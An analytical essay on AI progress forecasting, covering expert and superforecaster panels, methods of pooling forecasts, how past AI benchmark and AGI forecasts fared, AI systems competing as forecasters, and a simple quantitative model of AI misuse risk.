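In those three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. The organisers looked for experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to frontier models and think-tank staff. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

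Of about 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists, 280 completed a survey. The panel also included people recommended by other invitees. Participation was 11% among policy specialists and 3.5% among people in industry. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the target list but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, made up 14% of the list and 28% of those who answered.

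To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues weight the experts so that the panel resembles the list in age, experience, lab affiliation and several other traits. Weighting raises the share of lab staff to 16% and lowers that of effective altruists to 12%, and the main results hardly change. But it can't recover the views of people who didn't take part. Lab employees who answer surveys may know fewer confidential details than those who decline.

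Only 20 of the panel's 339 experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose all 20 knew of an unreleased model that made rapid progress certain, and all gave the highest forecasts. The panel's unweighted median would rise only to about the 53rd percentile of the other experts' answers. A panel median is therefore a poor way to detect inside knowledge, even when some insiders are on the panel.

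The industry experts' forecasts differ little from those of the academics and economists. The heads of the AI companies are the outliers, predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. They may have information that the panel lacks, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

### From a question to a pooled distribution

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, with background information, past data and resolution criteria. The criteria can be very detailed. Those for a question on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, exclude the hardest tier, which was still being added. They also specify who will decide the result if the benchmark's owner stops publishing scores, and allow for an adjustment if a model has trained on the problems.

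Some questions still had problems. The organisers dropped one about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. For another, about the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, panelists saw a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles by dragging points on a chart or typing numbers. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spend 90.

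Forecasters can also win prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score for probabilities and the pinball score for quantiles, so in principle they earn the most by answering honestly. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if the largest prizes go only to the top few, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, since a cautious forecast rarely finishes first.

Three quantiles leave most of a distribution blank. The organisers fill it in by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers: a beta distribution if the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage does, or a gamma distribution if it has only one of these. They then average the curves:

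$$F(x)=\sum_i w_iF_i(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives to an outcome of $x$ or less, and $w_i$ is that expert's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If expert $i$'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the pooled mean is $\mu$, the pooled variance is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{uncertainty within experts}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between experts}}$$

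Suppose one expert expects 10, another expects 30, and each has a standard deviation of 5. If their forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the average of their variances is 25 and the variance between their means is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the pooled variance. The pooled forecast therefore looks much more uncertain than either expert is.

The median expert's middle estimate was that 18% of work hours would be AI-assisted in 2030. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47%. The split was almost even across all the questions that allowed this calculation.

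The tails of the pooled forecast deserve much less trust than the middle. LEAP collects no estimates below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, so a one-in-a-hundred outcome read off the pooled curve depends mostly on the choice of a beta or gamma distribution.

### Three rules for the same three answers

Pooling single probabilities also involves a choice. Suppose three panelists give a disaster probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The three odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, so the pooled odds are

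$$\left(\tfrac{1}{99}\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times 1\right)^{1/3}\approx 0.104$$

which is a probability of 9.4%.

The rules differ more when a small group fears something that most people think very unlikely. Here are the results for a made-up panel of 100, in which 90 people give the event a probability of 0.1%:

| Pooling rule | The other 10 say 20% | The other 10 say 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1% | 8.1% |
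| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0.23% |

The worried minority's answers account for nearly all of the mean. The median doesn't depend on how worried they are, as long as they remain a minority. The geometric mean of odds changes a little with their answers, but it is very sensitive to answers near zero, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the most sceptical of the three panelists had said 0.001% instead of 1%, the forecast it gives would have fallen from 9.4% to 1.0%, while the mean would still have been about 20%.

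The best rule for combining forecasts depends on why people disagree. If the ten worried forecasters have seen alarming test results, the mean at least reflects their warning. If they misread the question, the median is safer. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs well across many contexts, and they use it for most of their results. That is reasonable for forecasts of electricity use or investment, but for a rare catastrophe it seems wrong to publish the median without also saying how many people gave a much higher number.

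None of these rules properly combines separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two calibrated forecasters start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that moves them to 80%. All three rules give 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%. This is one way pooling calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one, a problem Murphy and colleagues acknowledge for their own pooled distributions.

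### AGI by 2050, with and without the condition

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included the question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens before 2100, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

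All these years assume that the panel does agree before 2100. To remove the assumption, multiply by 80%:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply that AGI probably won't have arrived by 2050, so it is a misreading to say that they expect it by then. If the unconditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

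The multiplication is exact for one person but only approximate for medians, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Imagine three panelists:

| Panelist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 27%. Most of this gap comes from Panelist C, who thinks AGI will come soon or not at all. With some other combinations of answers, the true median would be above 40%. The institute could find the true median by multiplying each panelist's probabilities before taking the median.

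Median forecasts from separate questions can also be hard to reconcile. In the same wave, panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of it reaching 8 hours by 2030. Each increase is about 1.2 doublings, but the first takes eight months and the second takes more than three years.

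Some panelists may really expect a sharp slowdown, or may have read the second question as asking for something harder. Many may also have given a sensible-sounding answer to each question separately. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly as long as the median expert expected for the end of the year.

### The panel as judge

The AGI question depends on a vote because no outside fact would settle it. LEAP has three ways of resolving questions. The organisers prefer to use published data or independent research. Where neither exists, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. They may also score panelists by comparing their forecasts with each other's, though no question in the first three waves used this method.

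Letting the panel decide how a question resolves makes it possible to score a vague but important question. It also means that forecasters should predict the panel's judgment. Someone who is certain that AGI will first exist in 2040 should still answer "2045" if she expects her colleagues to take five years to accept it.

The delay could be especially long for a system that a company keeps to itself. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be commercially available, so a system that a developer uses only internally doesn't count, however capable it is. The panel may also end before the AGI question resolves, since the organisers have committed to running it for at least three years and the question runs to 2100.

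It is easy to mistake a forecast of a vote for the probability of an outcome, as happened with one question in the first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

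Two outside readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a small party to win 23% of the vote doesn't give it a 23% chance of winning the election. Let $p$ be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and $b$ the share if it isn't. LEAP scores such estimates by squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation:

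$$s=pa+(1-p)b$$

If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, then $a=100\%$ and $b=0$, and an answer of 23% means $p=23\%$. If she expects $a=80\%$ and $b=10\%$, the same answer means $p\approx19\%$. If she expects a badly divided panel, with $a=60\%$ and $b=20\%$, it means $p=7.5\%$.

Nobody knows how many panelists worked this out and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The institute changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, which describes the question accurately but doesn't settle how panelists understood it.

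The institute defended asking about the panel's verdict because it can score such a forecast and trusts the group's judgement more than any one member's. It also pointed out that its main findings didn't depend on this question, one of 18 in the paper, and the critics accepted that. They suggested asking for a personal probability as well as a prediction of the vote. This would take a few more minutes of the panelists' time and seems well worth it.

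One of the readers also objected to the scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes, but the original paper summarised it as progress levelling off close to current abilities. Panelists who expected even less progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the paper's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

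### A dispute over "bullish" superforecasters

In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A blog post accompanying the report called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the post had left out the reasons for the early date. Many of the superforecasters thought the test favoured AI. It compares new AI systems with a human result from 2024 on different questions, and adjusts statistically for difficulty. Many of its questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement.

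The test also gives AI many attempts. If 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of beating the human score by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

The full report included several of these reservations. The blog post had only a clause saying that people debated the milestone's significance. Good Judgment is right that the post's readers would miss most of the argument, but the 2028 forecast was a correct answer to the question asked. Good Judgment also has an interest in the matter, as it sells superforecasters' predictions and supplied the superforecasters for LEAP. The institute does not appear to have replied publicly.

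### How a definition moves a date by 56 years

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth round, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after screening. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at those venues.

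The survey's main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all the questions in that round matched those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording is unlikely to explain why the date moved 12 years earlier in 2023.

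Within a single round, though, a question's wording can shift the forecast by decades. When the latest survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. A LessWrong summary of the previous round, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no individual had to notice the conflict. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of things computers might do, while people asked about "every occupation" think of nurses and plumbers.

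LEAP's date is hard to reconcile with either answer. Its AGI needs no physical skills, has to beat professionals at only 90% of an occupation's useful tasks, and may cost more than they do. This should be easier than doing everything, including physical work, better and more cheaply. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, against 2042 for the harder target. (A footnote to the institute's own post defines AGI differently again, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

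The two surveys also had different respondents. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, while AI Impacts surveys only researchers who publish in the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. But LEAP found little difference between its groups of experts, so the mix of professions probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the two surveys' forecasts. A forecaster using any of these dates first needs to check which definition is closest to the event she cares about.

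AI Impacts' results also depend on the pooling rule. Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question combined, 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or more.

Even the format of an answer can change a forecast. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. One of LEAP's authors thinks this problem is specific to very small probabilities, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive may not be as sensitive to format. For rare disasters, however, format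 affects the result much more than the choice between mean and median does.

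## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The largest set of AI progress forecasts that are now old enough to check comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

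### The 2022 tournament

Four of those questions concerned how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
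| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

The Olympiad question illustrates how heavily the log score penalizes a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Lower scores are better, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 3.77, while the experts' 8.6% scores 2.45. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.02 and 0.09. By going lower than the experts, the superforecasters risked an extra loss of 1.32 for a possible gain of 0.07, which would improve their expected score only if the true chance of AI succeeding was below about 5%.

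Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the more cautious superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The people who expected more change were therefore more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all subjects, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

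Most individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

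Taking the median of many forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that most people share, and nearly everyone forecasting AI seems to have erred in the same direction.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so it gave the organisers little of the evidence they had hoped for about whose views on catastrophe to trust. A modest link is still possible. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would make any real correlation look smaller than it is.

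The tournament wasn't the first time forecasters underestimated AI progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress. Results on benchmarks such as MATH were far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

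The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so another large forecasting error is possible.

### Predicting 2025

Most of the 421 respondents to the AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 came through the outlet's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

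Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, so it is possible to check how often the outcome fell inside:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
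| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the last column may still use the old figure.)

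Of the 906 intervals, 702 (77%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. The share was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 906 intervals also covered only seven outcomes.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so the two errors roughly cancelled when the forecasts were combined.

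Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks because such scores would bring scrutiny. The second group misjudged what developers would disclose, which is a different mistake from underestimating what their models could do.

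The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The least accurate forecast, on chemical and biological risks, was low mainly because respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

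These are really forecasts of OpenAI's decisions. The question resolves the same way whether a company raises a rating because its model has become more dangerous or because its staff have become more cautious.

Forecasters did worst on revenue. They started from a figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date, since OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Many would still have guessed too low if they had started from the true value of about $6.4 billion, because they assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

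The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to infer that people who forecast the benchmarks well must also be right about 2030. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those with later dates. The respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within chance, so the benchmark results give little reason to prefer either group's dates.

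Entries for the 2026 survey closed on 25 January. It covers AI progress over the whole year, so nobody can grade it in full until the year ends.

### Forecasts that events overtook early

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is too new to have a proper track record, but two of its forecasts soon looked low. In late 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, more than four years earlier than the median expert expected.

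The benchmark's problems change over time, however. GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and models may do worse on later sets, although the question will still resolve at 33% or higher. A reader commented below the institute's post that the hard subset had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them while four earlier models had solved three between them. If the reader is right, each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. The forecast was too low, but with so few problems there is only weak evidence of how much too low.

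In May 2026, METR's measured 80% time horizon nearly reached the level that experts had forecast for the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the result had already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was not far below the superforecasters' 3.5 hours, with more than seven months to go.

Both of these questions concern a record, which can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Anyone who collects failed forecasts halfway through the year will find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters were unbiased. The Olympiad question has a similar problem. Forecasters predicted the year an AI would win gold, and the question had resolved by mid-2025 only because an AI had won.

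### AI 2027 and progress that came too slowly

The clearest example of the opposite error is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario places one year after its start would take about 18 months.

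The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result. The grade also depends on how they combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction, which they prefer, gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A preliminary update in July 2026, with more data, raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

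Some predictions were much too fast. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading AI company would reach a $500 billion valuation in June, four months before OpenAI did. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

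The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is treated as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. But the graph the group first published contained an error, and the horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in that graph.

One prediction was hard to grade, and may never be settled, because companies say so little about training compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they can't rule one out.

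The scenario places the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Because the scenario doesn't attach probabilities to its events, it can't be given a Brier score. The grade can show that the path was too fast, but not whether its authors were overconfident about it.

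### How much a run of misses proves

Forecasters erred in both directions, but they underestimated AI capabilities more often than they overestimated them. Whether these errors show bad calibration depends on how many independent tests the questions provide.

Take the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament. If their outcomes were independent, the superforecasters gave the whole combination a probability of

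$$0.093\times0.072\times0.201\times0.023\approx0.00003$$

or about 1 in 32,000. Nobody could call that good calibration. But the outcomes weren't independent, because a general improvement in AI would raise all four results. If the outcomes move together as closely as possible, the combination is as likely as the least likely of them, which is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, and the forecasts alone don't reveal where.

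More questions of the same kind don't help much. If every pair among $n$ questions has a correlation of $\rho$, together they provide about as much evidence about the average error as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions count as 1.9, and a thousand would still count as fewer than two. Metaculus gives some questions in its tournaments for AI forecasters special weights to counteract this.

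Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the whole forecasting record as one big mistake about AI progress between 2022 and 2026. They think forecasters should expect later results to fall back towards their forecasts.

That argument works well for forecasts from a single date, but less well for a series of them. Forecasters who had seen the surprises of 2023 could raise their estimates. If they were then calibrated, later results should have been about as likely to fall below their forecasts as above them. Steinhardt's forecasters, the 2022 tournament and LEAP made their forecasts in different years, and each set was too low. But these are perhaps only three tests, which partly overlap, and the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were roughly right overall. The record justifies raising a typical panel's forecast of AI benchmarks somewhat. It is weak evidence that the same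 people are badly calibrated in general, since the tournament's superforecasters matched the experts across all subjects despite their misses on AI.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and their progress has also surprised people. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

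AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems can use tools, web searches and several models at once, so they differ somewhat from what the trend line described.

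"Indistinguishable" means that the test found no reliable difference, which can also happen when a test is too weak to detect one. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human result dates from 2024. The institute acknowledges that comparing new systems with that result becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

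Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally work as a team and update theirs. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A system given market prices could score well by copying them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price given in the prompt. ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. Copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction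 for running 527 tests. The institute's own baseline models scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

This result shows that most entries on the leaderboard would have scored better by submitting the market price they were given. It isn't evidence that people forecast better than models, because the superforecasters also saw the prices.

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, with fresh human forecasts every season. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their past accuracy, answer questions alongside the best AI systems, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. For an event that happens, the score of the AI team is

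$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that each team gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, which on yes-or-no questions means that it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026, over 99 questions, it averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the following season, which is far too small a gap to tell from zero. Pros still took the top four places among individuals.

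The AI team was made up of the ten systems that had done best on other questions. A team of all 274 systems averaged −12.08, so pooling more forecasts doesn't always improve the result.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster wrote a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks it nearly can.

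### What short questions leave untested

Most of this success is on questions that resolve within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what petrol will cost in April. These questions usually have plenty of past data, and the right answer is often that little will change. In the spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus tells its own AI systems that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which is sensible for petrol prices but would have been bad advice for forecasting AI benchmarks in 2022.

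AI forecasters seem to have inherited this weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating AI. Its example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling the system to assume fast AI progress doesn't work, because it just raises all its estimates about AI without thinking through the consequences.

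Conditional questions are another weak point for AI systems. These questions matter because someone deciding on a safety policy wants to know what would happen with and without it. When the institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They have improved since, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The institute is also preparing tests with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They can't do that in the real world, but the tests should at least show whether a system that forecasts well can also identify causes.

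There is hardly any evidence of how well AI systems forecast many years ahead. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks people are still better at such forecasts, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this. Testing them on old questions doesn't solve the problem, because a model's training data may already include the answers. Relying on a forecast for 2040 from a system that won a four-month tournament therefore means assuming, without evidence, that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

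## Models that build misuse risk from its parts

Most of the forecasts graded so far concern what AI systems can do. A government or company choosing safeguards also needs to know how much harm people will do with these systems, and test scores don't measure that. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark gets the same score whether ten or ten thousand criminal groups want to use it, and whether their victims are careless or well defended.

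Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticize AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and none for the risk itself. Regulators have begun to ask for more than capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, neither of which a benchmark score measures.

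A risk model connects the two by multiplying a few factors:

$$\text{expected harm per year}=N\times a\times p\times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of people or groups who carry out a given type of attack, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the harm from each success. AI can raise any of the four, but a hacking benchmark mainly helps estimate $p$.

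### A made-up example

Suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That is 200 attempts, 10 successes and $10 million of harm a year.

Suppose AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.2, the attempts per group by 1.5, the chance of success by 1.4 and the harm per success by 1.1. No single increase is large, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.77, to $27.7 million.

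Nobody would know those multipliers exactly, so a forecaster should give each one a range:

| Factor | Without AI | Middle estimate of multiplier | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.4 | 0.93 to 2.1 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | 1.1 | 0.55 to 2.2 |

The first and third multipliers could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the other two by a factor of 2. If all four turned out at the bottom of their ranges, the harm would be $3.1 million, and if all four turned out at the top, it would be $249 million. But if the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. With a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each multiplier, the combined 90% range is a factor of

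$$\exp\sqrt{2(\ln1.5)^2+2(\ln2)^2}\approx3.1$$

in either direction, which gives $8.9 million to $86 million. The bottom of this range is below the original $10 million, so the forecaster can't quite rule out that AI makes no difference.

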